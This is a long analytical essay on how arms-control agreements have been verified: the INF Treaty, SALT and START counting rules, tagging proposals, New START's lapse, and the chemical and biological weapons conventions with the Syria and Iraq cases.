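The problem extended to missile bases, because the Soviet Union could convert an SS-20 base into an SS-25 base. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the sliding garage roofs at one SS-25 base and move the missiles outside for American satellites to photograph. This right expired after three years, or earlier if a treaty on long-range weapons replaced it.

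These measures seem to have addressed the problem well, but they required inspecting weapons that the Soviet Union was entitled to keep, which is usually unnecessary under a ban. Lajoie described his staff as "poking around a Soviet ICBM to verify a treaty pertaining only to IRBM", meaning that they examined an intercontinental missile to check a ban on intermediate-range ones. The job was manageable because missiles are large, each country had only one such plant to watch, and the inspectors had measured a real SS-20. They also didn't have to count the SS-25s, a task left to the later START treaty.

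### Whose missile was it?

The SS-23 missile caused a different difficulty. Soviet officials said it could fly only 400 kilometres, which would have put it outside the treaty. Gorbachev agreed to include it anyway, and the Soviet Union destroyed 239 of the missiles, which some of its officers long resented. After the treaty was signed, more SS-23s were found in the hands of Soviet allies in Eastern Europe.

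The treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union. An SS-23 in East Germany was therefore a violation if it belonged to the Soviet army, but not if it belonged to the East German army. Ownership is usually a problem for quotas, but it also complicated this ban because the ban covered only two countries' missiles.

The United States refused to negotiate over an ally's weapons. West Germany owned 72 Pershing IA missiles with American warheads, and the Soviet Union wanted the treaty to require West Germany to scrap them as well. Chancellor Helmut Kohl broke the deadlock by promising to dismantle the missiles separately. According to Richter, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria operated the same types of shorter-range missile as the Soviet army. These four countries and West Germany scrapped their missiles voluntarily between 1991 and 2002, without INF inspections.

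More inspections at the listed Soviet bases would not have prevented the surprise, because the treaty did not cover missiles supplied to allies. The negotiators could have closed this gap by banning those missiles too, or at least by requiring both sides to declare them.

### The 9M729

A dispute over Russia's ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, ended the treaty. American officials first accused Russia of a violation in 2014, but for several years they said little in public about which missile they meant. In February 2017 an unnamed official told Reuters that Russia had moved from testing the weapon to deploying it. The Moscow Times (2017) reported that a senior member of parliament, Konstantin Kosachev, called the allegation part of an information war, and that the Kremlin's spokesman said nobody had formally notified Russia of a problem.

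The following month General Paul Selva, the second most senior officer in the US armed forces, confirmed the deployment to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, he said that Russia had deliberately placed the missile where it threatened NATO facilities. By the end of 2017 the United States had publicly identified the missile and its manufacturer, but Russia continued to deny that it could fly as far as the United States claimed. In October 2018 the Congressional Research Service still saw little sign that Russia's position had changed.

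The treaty's exceptions made the accusation harder to prove. Both countries could keep cruise missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft. They could also test a sea-launched missile from land if the launcher was fixed in place, used only for tests and looked different from a combat launcher. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said that Russia had used the testing exception as cover by first flying the 9M729 to well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flying the same missile to less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one.

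If Coats was right, each set of tests could have looked lawful on its own. The first would have looked like tests of a naval missile, and the second like tests of a ground-launched missile with too short a range for the treaty to cover. To establish a violation, analysts had to show that both sets involved the same missile. Nitze had expected the ban on flight tests to make any hidden SS-20s less reliable over time, but it gave much less protection against a new cruise missile that a country could develop under the naval exception.

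Russia made a similar accusation in return. The United States had installed missile-defence interceptors on land in Europe, using a version of the Mark 41 launcher from its warships. Russia said that these launchers could also fire cruise missiles, which would make them illegal on land. In *Rising from the Ashes*, Thielmann, Meier and Zagorski (2019) observe that the dispute had by then narrowed to what two known weapon systems could do. They thought the obvious next step was for experts from each country to examine the other's equipment.

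There was a precedent for this. In 1987, the two governments responded to doubts about their 1974 limit on underground nuclear tests by agreeing on a joint experiment. American monitors would take measurements at the test site instead of relying only on signals received abroad (The Moscow Times, 2018).

Experts inspecting a parked missile would still have had to estimate its range, although measuring the fuel tank would have helped. Inspection would therefore have given a less direct answer than measuring an explosion. In January 2019 Russia displayed the 9M729 and gave its range as 480 kilometres, but the display did not settle the dispute.

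By then the treaty's inspections had been over for more than 17 years. It is doubtful that continuing them would have exposed the 9M729, because short-notice inspections covered only sites on the 1987 lists, as updated, and a new missile could have been kept elsewhere. American intelligence agencies had detected it without inspections. The loss of regular contact between the two sides may have mattered more. Thielmann and colleagues write that the joint commission for resolving disputes lost momentum and standing once the inspections ended. It met to discuss the accusations in 2016 and for the last time in December 2017.

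Final talks failed in January 2019. On 2 February the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia announced its own suspension a month later. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Thielmann and colleagues blame both governments for missing the chance to save it. They write that the Trump administration, worried about China's growing forces, increasingly saw the treaty as a burden and never seemed to have a strategy for bringing Russia back into compliance.

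### How much of the success was due to zero?

Gottemoeller thought that the total ban had made the treaty easier to verify, and the two drafts support this. Because the treaty allowed no missiles, negotiators could also ban production and test flights, and from 1991 neither side had to keep counting the other's missiles. However, the data exchange and the inspections of declared sites did not depend on a total ban. They were already part of the American plan for a treaty that would have left each side 100 warheads, and they supplied most of the evidence that the 2,692 missiles had been eliminated.

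The missiles were also unusually easy for inspectors to spot. Lajoie said they were large, with "a very obvious physical signature". The hardest problems arose when that signature was not enough, because a lawful missile had a similar stage, an ally owned the same model, or a cruise missile's legality depended on its range and launcher. A limit of zero did little to resolve these cases, since each depended on whether the treaty covered the missile at all.

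The treaty became possible in 1987 mainly because Gorbachev was willing to accept both large cuts and foreign inspectors. Verification doesn't explain the timing, since zero was no harder to check in 1981, when Moscow rejected it. Harahan notes that the United States had been proposing on-site inspections to the Soviet Union for more than 30 years, but few agreements had included them. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, considered the new Soviet position on verification a symbol of growing trust.

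Goodwill may even have mattered more than the inspectors. The earlier arms treaties had relied on national technical means, such as satellites, rather than on-site inspectors. Yet in 1985 an American general testified that the Soviet Union had complied with "the large majority" of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*.

A single treaty cannot show exactly how much each of these things contributed, because all of them were present from 1988 to 1991. The years after 2001 are more informative because the ban was still in force, but inspections had stopped and relations between the two governments were getting worse. The governments could not agree on whether the ban covered the 9M729, and by 2019 neither was willing to take the steps needed to find out.

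## How have numerical ceilings been verified, and do labels close the gap?

The INF Treaty removed one class of missile, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept thousands of nuclear weapons that could reach each other's territory. Neither was ready to give those up, so they negotiated limits on how many each could have. Counting weapons was difficult, so they mostly limited things that satellites could see.

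### Counting launchers

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a first agreement in 1972 and a second in 1979. Both limited launchers, such as underground silos and the missile tubes on submarines. Silos take a long time to dig and stay in place, so satellites could find and count them. Satellites could not count the missiles in a storage shed or the warheads under a missile's nose cone. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, explains that checking warhead numbers would have required on-site inspections, which Moscow refused.

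To limit warheads anyway, the negotiators used a counting rule, which sets in advance how many weapons each visible item counts as, regardless of how many it holds. Under SALT, every missile of a given type counted as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner had put on that type in a test. American sensors could observe the tests, so nobody had to look inside the silos. The count could still be wrong. The Soviet SS-18 counted as carrying ten warheads, but according to Dewey, many American intelligence experts believed it carried at least 14.

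The two countries kept this approach in START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991. The State Department's *START Treaty* text counted a silo as holding a missile even after its crew had moved the missile elsewhere on the base. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, though it could carry 20 of the missiles. A bomber that carried only other nuclear weapons, such as bombs, counted as one warhead.

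Under these rules, each side could have 6,000 warheads, but the real number could be much higher. President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, estimated in a briefing paper, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* (1989), that the draft treaty would let each side have 8,000 to 9,000 weapons or more. He also noted that counting a fixed number per bomber avoided having to check the real load, which could change rapidly. American officials accepted the gap partly because bombers take hours to arrive and seemed less suited to a surprise attack, and partly because the United States was ahead in bombers.

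Counting rules make a ceiling easier to verify by changing what is counted. They work well for silos and bombers, which are hard to hide, but poorly for missiles carried on trucks.

### One missile, two possible rules

A mobile missile moves by road or rail so that an enemy cannot target it, and this also makes it hard to count. Dewey describes how little the United States knew about the SS-20 in 1987. American satellites could count the missile's canisters and the sliding-roof garages that housed them, but not the missiles inside. Estimates of spare missiles ranged from one to five per launcher. In 1986, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior officers, had reported that 36 launchers were "currently unlocated".

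The START talks offer an unusually direct comparison because negotiators considered both a ban and a ceiling for long-range mobile missiles. President Reagan proposed the ban in November 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *One-Upmanship on Missiles?*, it would have required the United States to abandon the Midgetman, a small missile still in development, and the Soviet Union to give up its SS-24 and SS-25.

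Scowcroft's briefing paper confirms that verification was the main reason. The United States could not count Soviet mobile missiles accurately, and it feared that Moscow might hide enough missiles and launchers to matter in a crisis. The paper's second reason was that Congress might never pay for American mobile missiles, in which case the United States would have given up very little by accepting a ban.

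The proposed ban was also useful in bargaining. In *Memorandum From the Chief Negotiator on Strategic Offensive Arms (Lehman)*, Ronald Lehman advised Reagan that dropping the ban would give the Soviets a concession they had not earned. He suggested keeping it while asking them how they would solve the verification problem.

By 1989 the ban conflicted with American plans. Silos had become highly vulnerable to attack, and Bush had asked Congress to pay for two mobile missiles, the Midgetman on roads and the larger MX on trains. That June, *Note From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* passed on the views of Dick Cheney, the defence secretary. Cheney wanted to keep the ban until the Soviet Union had agreed to effective verification and Congress had committed to the American missiles. If the United States dropped the ban sooner, he argued, it would lose its leverage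 and might get a treaty under which only the Soviet Union had mobile missiles, in numbers nobody could check.

In September, Secretary of State James Baker announced that the United States would drop the ban once Congress funded an American mobile missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Not Dragging Feet but Is Cautious on New Arms Pact*. He did not make the change conditional on better verification. A Los Angeles Times opinion article, *Mobile Missile Deal Is Shot Full of Holes*, had already objected to the expected move to a ceiling, arguing that "there is simply no way to verify such limitations."

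Bush returned to a narrower ban in March 1990. The State Department's *Preface* to its published START records says he proposed eliminating mobile missiles with more than one warhead after two senators warned him that his new weapons programmes would not survive in Congress without a major arms-control breakthrough. There was also a verification argument for the ban. Some officials had pointed out in 1989 that each multiple-warhead missile the United States missed could add ten warheads to the Soviet force, while a hidden Midgetman or SS-25 would add one.

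The treaty Bush and Gorbachev signed in 1991 allowed both kinds but capped warheads on mobile intercontinental missiles at 1,100. It banned mobile launchers only for "heavy" missiles, the largest class.

American officials clearly believed that a ban on mobile missiles would be easier to verify, and they gave it up mainly because they wanted such missiles themselves. Even so, this ban would have been harder to check than the INF ban. The Soviet Union kept SS-24s in silos as well as on trains, so an SS-24 in a warehouse could have been a lawful spare for a silo or an unlawful one for a train.

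### What START used instead

Once mobile missiles were lawful, the negotiators needed another way to make an illegal one stand out. One answer was to restrict where the lawful ones could be.

Each road-mobile launcher had to be based in a "restricted area" of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers. The garages there could not have room for more launchers than the owner had declared. The launchers could make routine trips within a surrounding deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of England. They could leave that area only to relocate or, in a crisis, to disperse.

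The rule in effect banned mobile missiles from most of the country. If a satellite photographed a launcher outside every declared area, and the owner had not reported a relocation or dispersal, the photograph would be evidence of a violation even if nobody had counted the launchers.

It worked less well inside the deployment areas, where the treaty also let each side camouflage its missiles. Neither military wanted its own missiles to be easy to find. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)* (1988), Colin Powell told Reagan that the areas could be made large enough to meet most of the Joint Chiefs' concerns. American intelligence agencies thought that monitoring would improve if no more than about a tenth of the missiles were allowed away from their bases at once. But one plan for basing the Midgetman might have put 30 per cent of those missiles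 outside their bases.

The treaty also covered spare missiles, which either side could use to reload launchers or suddenly exceed the limits. Each side could have at most 250 mobile missiles that were not on launchers, and had to store them at least 100 kilometres from the deployment areas for missiles of that type. Richard Burt, in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation*, reported that the Soviet Union had tried to exclude SS-24s meant for silos from this limit, then agreed to include them. The Soviet Union therefore could not excuse a spare SS-24 by saying it was meant for a silo.

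Inspectors counted new missiles by watching the gates of the factories that made them, as they already did at Votkinsk under the INF Treaty. Each mobile missile also had a "unique identifier", a number no other missile could have. Before a new missile left a monitored factory, its owner had to tell the inspectors its number. The State Department's *Notification Protocol* also required the owner to include the number when reporting changes in the data on its mobile missiles.

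The numbers helped inspectors keep track of missiles that moved between inspections. Suppose inspectors find 30 missiles at one base in January and 40 at another in June. If ten numbers appear on both lists, the inspectors know they have seen 60 different missiles, not 70. They can also compare the numbers with the owner's latest reports and ask why a missile listed at one base has turned up at another.

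After an exercise in which missiles left their base, inspectors could also check that the missiles back at the base and those still away did not total more than the declared number. They could examine the front of a missile to see whether it carried too many warheads, and visit certain suspect sites to look for secret assembly of mobile missiles. Satellites and other national technical means still collected most of the information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), and inspections were meant to confirm what the two sides had reported.

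### Turning a ceiling into a ban

START's numbered missiles were a modest version of an idea that Fetter and Garwin had developed over the previous decade. If a treaty allows 100 missiles, the other side supplies exactly 100 labels, or "tags", and the owner attaches one to each missile. Any missile without a label is then illegal. This turns the ceiling into a ban on unlabelled missiles, so inspectors who find one can establish a violation without knowing the total. Proposals to register AI chips rely on the same idea.

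They give the example of a treaty that limits the number of troops in part of Central Europe. The other side prints one identity card for each soldier allowed, and each soldier puts a thumbprint on a card within two or three days of receiving it. An inspector who meets a soldier without a valid card has found a violation. The inspector does not have to learn how many soldiers are in the region or where their units are, information that could expose a weakness in the region's defences.

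Labels also depend on the two sides agreeing on who counts as a soldier. In the example, the person without a card may be a police officer or a customs agent with an automatic weapon, and without that agreement the missing card does not prove a violation.

Inspectors also have to get close enough to read a label, because a satellite photograph does not show whether a missile has one. In the earlier example, a satellite had a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing at least one of ten missiles hidden under a ban. If, under a ceiling with labels, each of ten hidden missiles has only a 5 per cent chance of being seen up close, inspectors will miss all ten with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60, and find at least one about 40 per cent of the time.

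| Illegal missiles | Ban: satellite sees at least one | Ceiling of 100 with labels: inspectors find at least one | Ceiling of 100 without labels: satellite count reaches 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 6% |
| 5 | 97% | 23% | 12% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 25% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 64% | 61% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 87% | 97% |

If there are ten extra missiles, labels raise the chance of detection from 25 to 40 per cent. An unlabelled missile is also stronger evidence than a count of 59, because it proves a violation rather than only raising suspicion. When the violation is larger, such as 40 extra missiles, a satellite count would detect it more often than a round of label checks, though inspectors could use both.

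More inspections raise the chance of detection. If each round gives a fresh 5 per cent chance of finding each missile, five rounds will catch the country with ten illegal missiles 92 per cent of the time. It would take 14 rounds to match the satellite's chance of catching a violation in a single pass under a ban.

All these figures apply only if inspectors could come across the hidden missiles. If inspectors are allowed to visit only declared sites and the owner keeps the ten missiles elsewhere, the chance of finding any of them is zero, no matter how many visits they make.

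### What a label has to do

The most obvious way to cheat is to copy a label. Fetter and Garwin suggest mixing glitter into a layer of epoxy glue on each missile and photographing the pattern in three dimensions. The owner can know exactly what the pattern looks like and still be unable to reproduce it. An electronic label could instead hold a series of secret numbers and erase each one after an inspector reads it, so that overhearing one reading would not help a forger with the next.

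A label must also stay on its weapon. A label on a tank's fender would be of little use, because a crew could move the fender from tank to tank and get many tanks past the inspectors with one label. The turret is a better place, since it is valuable and hard to remove. Missiles usually sit in canisters, and an owner could swap the missile inside a labelled canister for an illegal one. The canister therefore needs a seal, perhaps a mesh made from a single optical fibre that cannot be cut without interrupting the light inside it.

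Marking missiles so they can be counted also creates risks for their owner. A radio beacon on every missile would make counting easy, but an enemy could use the beacons to target the missiles. A label might also contain a hidden sensor. To guard against this, Fetter and Garwin propose that the side making the labels supply twice as many as needed, so that the owner can choose half at random and take them apart.

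START's identifiers met few of these conditions. According to the State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, the identifier was the missile's production number, which the owner applied using its own technology. For existing missiles in canisters, the number was only on the canister. The owner's escorts also chose where inspectors stood to read it.

Such a number is easy to copy. An owner could paint number 57 on two missiles, and inspectors would notice only if they saw both and could tell that the sightings were not of the same missile. They relied on factory monitoring, movement reports and the risk that cheating would produce an inconsistency. This was probably enough to deter cheating at declared bases, but the number was not the forgery-proof label that the theory requires.

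Labels also depend on a complete baseline declaration. Dewey imagined that the Soviet Union had accepted an American estimate of 440 SS-20 launchers when it had 800. If inspectors had labelled the 440, the other 360 would have been illegal from the first day, but the labels would not have helped inspectors find them. Glaser, DeLand and colleagues write in *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept* (2016) that there is "no silver bullet" for finding undeclared nuclear warheads.

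Warheads raise a further difficulty because a government may refuse to let foreigners attach anything to them. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, a study from Sandia National Laboratories and Princeton University, revisits a proposal from the early 1990s to keep the label separate from the weapon. The owner would hold one "buddy tag" for each permitted warhead, and inspectors arriving at short notice would check that the numbers of warheads and tags at the site matched. The inspectors would not have to touch a warhead, but they would still need access to the building.

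### New START without inspectors

The New START treaty shows how a ceiling fares when inspectors lose access. It took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms*. New START counted the warheads each missile actually carried, rather than the fixed number START had assigned to it. This made the ceiling more accurate but also made inspections more important, because satellites cannot detect how many warheads a missile carries.

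New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. American inspectors could no longer read the identifiers that were still on Russian missiles.

The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* reports that the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty by refusing inspections but never formally accused it of exceeding the limits. In the same article, Gottemoeller said American intelligence could tell on its own whether Russia was keeping its promises.

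For warheads, the official record was less certain. In its compliance report for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the US government judged that Russia had probably been near the limit for much of that year and might at times have gone slightly over it. The American analysts could not say whether Russia had 1,540 warheads or 1,560, and a ceiling without inspections is likely to produce this kind of finding.

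The doubt probably mattered little for American security. Scowcroft's 1989 paper argued that 500 extra weapons would be unlikely to matter if each side had 10,000, but could matter a great deal if each had 1,000. A slight excess over 1,550 would be far smaller than 500. But the doubt left room for political argument. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, President Trump said that it was "being grossly violated" (DW, 2026), a much stronger claim than the one in the compliance report.

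In September 2025, Russia offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year, without verification. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States let the treaty expire without replying, leaving no legally binding limit on the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. A few days later, Russia said it would respect the old limits as long as the United States did (Wolf, 2026). Each side must now judge the other's numbers mainly with its own satellites and intelligence, as in the SALT years, but without the SALT counting rule for warheads.

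### How much of the advantage do labels recover?

Fetter and Garwin write that labels make a ceiling, in principle, as easy to monitor as a ban. They also write, more cautiously, that labels can keep "many" of a ban's advantages. Their later chapter in *Tags* (Fetter and Garwin 1990) repeats the more cautious claim for a proposed treaty on more than 140,000 conventional weapons in 21 countries.

Labels close only part of the gap between ceilings and bans. If nobody can forge or move the labels, a single unlabelled item proves a violation, just as a single banned item does under a ban. Labels also spare inspectors from visiting every site at once. But a ceiling still allows the factories, test flights and trained crews that a ban would eliminate. Checking labels at the known factories, test ranges and repair shops would force a cheat to build secret ones, but a government that decided to leave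 the treaty could still expand its force quickly.

The chance of detection that labels recover depends on how often inspectors can get close enough to read them. In the example, the chance was 40 per cent instead of 99.9, because only 5 per cent of the hidden missiles were likely to come within reading distance. Fetter and Garwin describe a way to narrow the gap without more inspectors, in which each label would record its own movements. If a satellite saw a missile on a road, the owner would have to show from the records that a labelled missile had been there at that time. A satellite sighting could then be nearly as conclusive as under a ban, unless the illegal missile was travelling close to a lawful one. But the owner would have to reveal where some of its missiles had been, and trust that this would not help anyone predict where they would go next.

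Giving inspectors access has other drawbacks for both sides. Scowcroft's paper warned that factory monitoring would take a lot of money and staff. As in the INF talks, a right to inspect suspect sites would also apply in the United States, where sensitive sites included the CIA's headquarters and the plant building the B-2 stealth bomber. For every site Washington excluded, Moscow could exclude one of its own. The American position in 1989 was therefore that inspections should be compulsory only at an agreed list of sites, mostly rocket-motor plants, and that the host could refuse them elsewhere. Cheney's Defense Department expected the Soviet Union to refuse inspection of any plant where it was cheating.

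## What happens when the banned thing also has lawful uses?

Under a ban, a single sighting proves a violation only if the object has no lawful explanation. An SS-20 missile on a Soviet road after 1991 would have had none, but a tank of chlorine, a fermenter or a uranium centrifuge usually has one. Arms-control specialists call such things dual-use because they have both permitted and prohibited uses.

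In the earlier satellite example, one pass had a 99.9 per cent chance of exposing a country that hid ten banned missiles. Suppose the same country also has 100 civilian space rockets that look identical from above. The analyst then faces the same counting problem as under a ceiling of 100 missiles, and the chance of catching the cheat falls to 25 per cent. The ban may even be harder to check than the ceiling, because a ban on missiles doesn't limit space rockets, so the analyst may not know whether to expect 100 of them or 110.

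### Telling the two uses apart

Almost every weapon shares technology with some civilian product, so the label "dual-use" does little to explain why states can control some technologies and not others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe instead sort technologies by two variables.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one. It depends on physical appearance, whether the two versions share a development path, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly one can become the other. A battleship's armour and heavy guns set it apart from a merchant ship. If two versions are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to get closer and look at more.

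Integration, meaning how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology, affects how much an inspector would learn beyond whether a country is complying with the ban. A foreign inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, but one at a drone factory may learn about many other weapons and products.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
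| Few uses | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checking | Nuclear technology: agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Warships, aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none | Satellites since 1970, cyber weapons: no new agreements |

Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, but its intelligence agencies had found that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States therefore wanted to inspect both programmes, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the SALT agreements followed.

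By the late 1970s, peaceful and hostile spacecraft had become harder to tell apart, because one that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators kept asking for it to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about other American systems. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to run into both problems.

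A ban can be harder to verify than a ceiling. Governments could not find a way to verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons, yet the Washington naval treaty of 1922 set ceilings on battleship tonnage without any inspectors. Foreign intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction, but they were less good at judging its weight, and several navies later built cruisers heavier than they admitted.

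Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies over 29 periods and judged that 23 of the periods strongly supported their theory and none contradicted it. Some of that support is weak. They count the lack of any treaty on motor vehicles as strong evidence, although they record no attempt to negotiate one. They also give chemical weapons and modern biological weapons the same two scores, rating both as having few military uses and many civilian ones, and as hard to distinguish by use. Yet they say inspectors can handle chemical weapons but not biological weapons, so something beyond the two scores must explain the difference.

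### Chemical weapons and the ceilings inside a ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapon but defines much of it by purpose. According to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds "types and quantities" that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical attack. But munitions specifically designed to spread poison are chemical weapons whatever their owner intends.

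Inspectors cannot observe intent, so the drafters added numerical criteria. They sorted the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how much they are needed for peaceful industry.

| Schedule | Examples | Main number |
|---|---|---|
| 1: almost no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | A country may hold at most 1 tonne in total |
| 2: some peaceful use | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas and of some inks | A plant must be declared above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
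| 3: large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | A plant must be declared if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year |

The one-tonne limit is a numerical ceiling within a ban. Government laboratories need small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks and antidotes, so a flask of sarin may be lawful. To determine whether it is, an inspector has to check whether the laboratory has permission and whether its stock matches the records.

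The numbers for the other two schedules determine which plants have to report, not how much they may produce. A plant that makes 29 tonnes of phosgene a year does not have to declare it, although that amount would fill thousands of artillery shells. The drafters in effect accepted that production below these thresholds could go undetected, because inspecting every small chemical plant in the world would have been impractical.

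Chlorine is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals because waterworks and plastics manufacturers use too much of it, but it becomes a chemical weapon when an air force drops it on a town. In 2020 the OPCW's governing council told Syria to declare any sarin it had, along with any "chlorine that is not intended for purposes not prohibited under the Convention". The rule for chlorine depended on its intended use, so Syria had to disclose its own intentions to comply.

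Chemical companies accepted inspections but lobbied for limits on them to protect trade secrets, according to Vaynman and Volpe. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" at short notice, including at an undeclared site, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

### What inspectors could settle in Syria

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, a few weeks after rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. It then declared its stocks and factories. Inspectors later verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Other countries destroyed the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014.

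After 12 years of work, the OPCW still could not establish that Syria's list of its chemical weapons was complete and did not accept it as accurate. Its staff had raised 26 issues since 2014 and resolved seven. The others involved potentially large quantities of undeclared poison and munitions. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and the OPCW had information about more than 100 others.

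Samples and interviews could show that the declaration was inconsistent, but not where a missing bomb was or whether it still existed. The breakthrough came after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, when a new government opened sites and handed over papers. In March 2026 the OPCW reported that it had begun a complete inventory of the old programme, in effect rebuilding the baseline declaration.

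Two months later its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (UN News, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, credited the documents and access the new government had provided. *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. By October, Syria had submitted about 100,000 documents, according to the state news agency's *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026).

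The munitions were clear evidence because a bomb designed for poison gas has no lawful use. Other finds took longer to interpret. Inspectors sampled some buried barrels in August 2025 and needed laboratory tests to establish that the contents included a chemical warfare agent. They found a second agent only after taking more samples in January. At another location, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria reported them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

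Syria's example therefore supports one part of the argument for bans, because once inspectors found a bomb, they did not have to check it against a permitted number. But the ban did little to bring inspectors to the bomb, and it took a change of government to get them there.

### Biological weapons and a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors, no list of controlled agents and no declaration thresholds. The Soviet Union signed it and then built an enormous secret weapons programme, partly inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, which was plausible because livestock do catch anthrax. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged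 the weapons programme only in 1992.

A one-tonne ceiling is a meaningful limit on sarin, because a government that wants more has to buy ingredients and run a chemical plant. It is much less meaningful for bacteria, because they multiply. If a gram of bacteria doubled every hour and never ran short of food or space, it would grow to about a tonne in 20 hours, since 2^20 is roughly a million. Real growth is slower and depends on the size of the tank, but a small, lawful sample can still be the start of a weapon. The tank may be a fermenter that makes vaccine for the rest of the year, and its operators can sterilise it before inspectors arrive.

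Conversion speed helps explain why chemical and biological weapons fared differently despite their identical scores. It is part of what Vaynman and Volpe mean by distinguishability, but a scale with only "high" and "low" gives the same rating to a chemical plant that takes months to convert and a fermenter that takes days.

From 1995 to 2001, negotiators tried to add a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention with declarations, visits to relevant sites and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the measures would not catch cheats and would put commercial and national-security secrets at risk.

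There were other reasons too. American drug companies disliked routine visits. The US government was running secret projects to defend against germ weapons, and in September 2001 The New York Times revealed that one of them had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The government considered this lawful defensive research, but a foreign inspector might have disagreed. Several developing countries also wanted the protocol to loosen Western controls on exports of biological equipment, which Western governments resisted. And the new Bush administration was sceptical of arms treaties.

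European governments were willing to accept the draft because they thought imperfect inspections were better than none. Nobody tried the inspections, so the failure of the talks is weak evidence that inspections could not have worked. It is stronger evidence that governments will refuse intrusive inspections when they expect to reveal a lot and learn little.

### Iraq and the missing records

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and all missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres. Iraq declared some of what it had and hid the rest. That summer it secretly destroyed many of the hidden weapons, which brought it closer to compliance but also removed the best evidence of compliance. Iraq lost further credibility by denying until 1995 that it had ever made biological weapons.

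Inspectors used a material balance to try to reconstruct what had happened. They took the quantity Iraq had made or imported, subtracted what it had used and destroyed, and compared the result with what they found. An error in any of these figures left a discrepancy that looked like a hidden weapon.

Iraq said it had used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document recorded only 13,000. That left 6,500 bombs unaccounted for, which could have held about 1,000 tonnes of poison. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, reported the discrepancy to the Security Council in January 2003. The next month he warned members not to jump to the conclusion that the poison existed, though he could not rule it out. Iraq might have hidden the bombs or kept poor records during the war.

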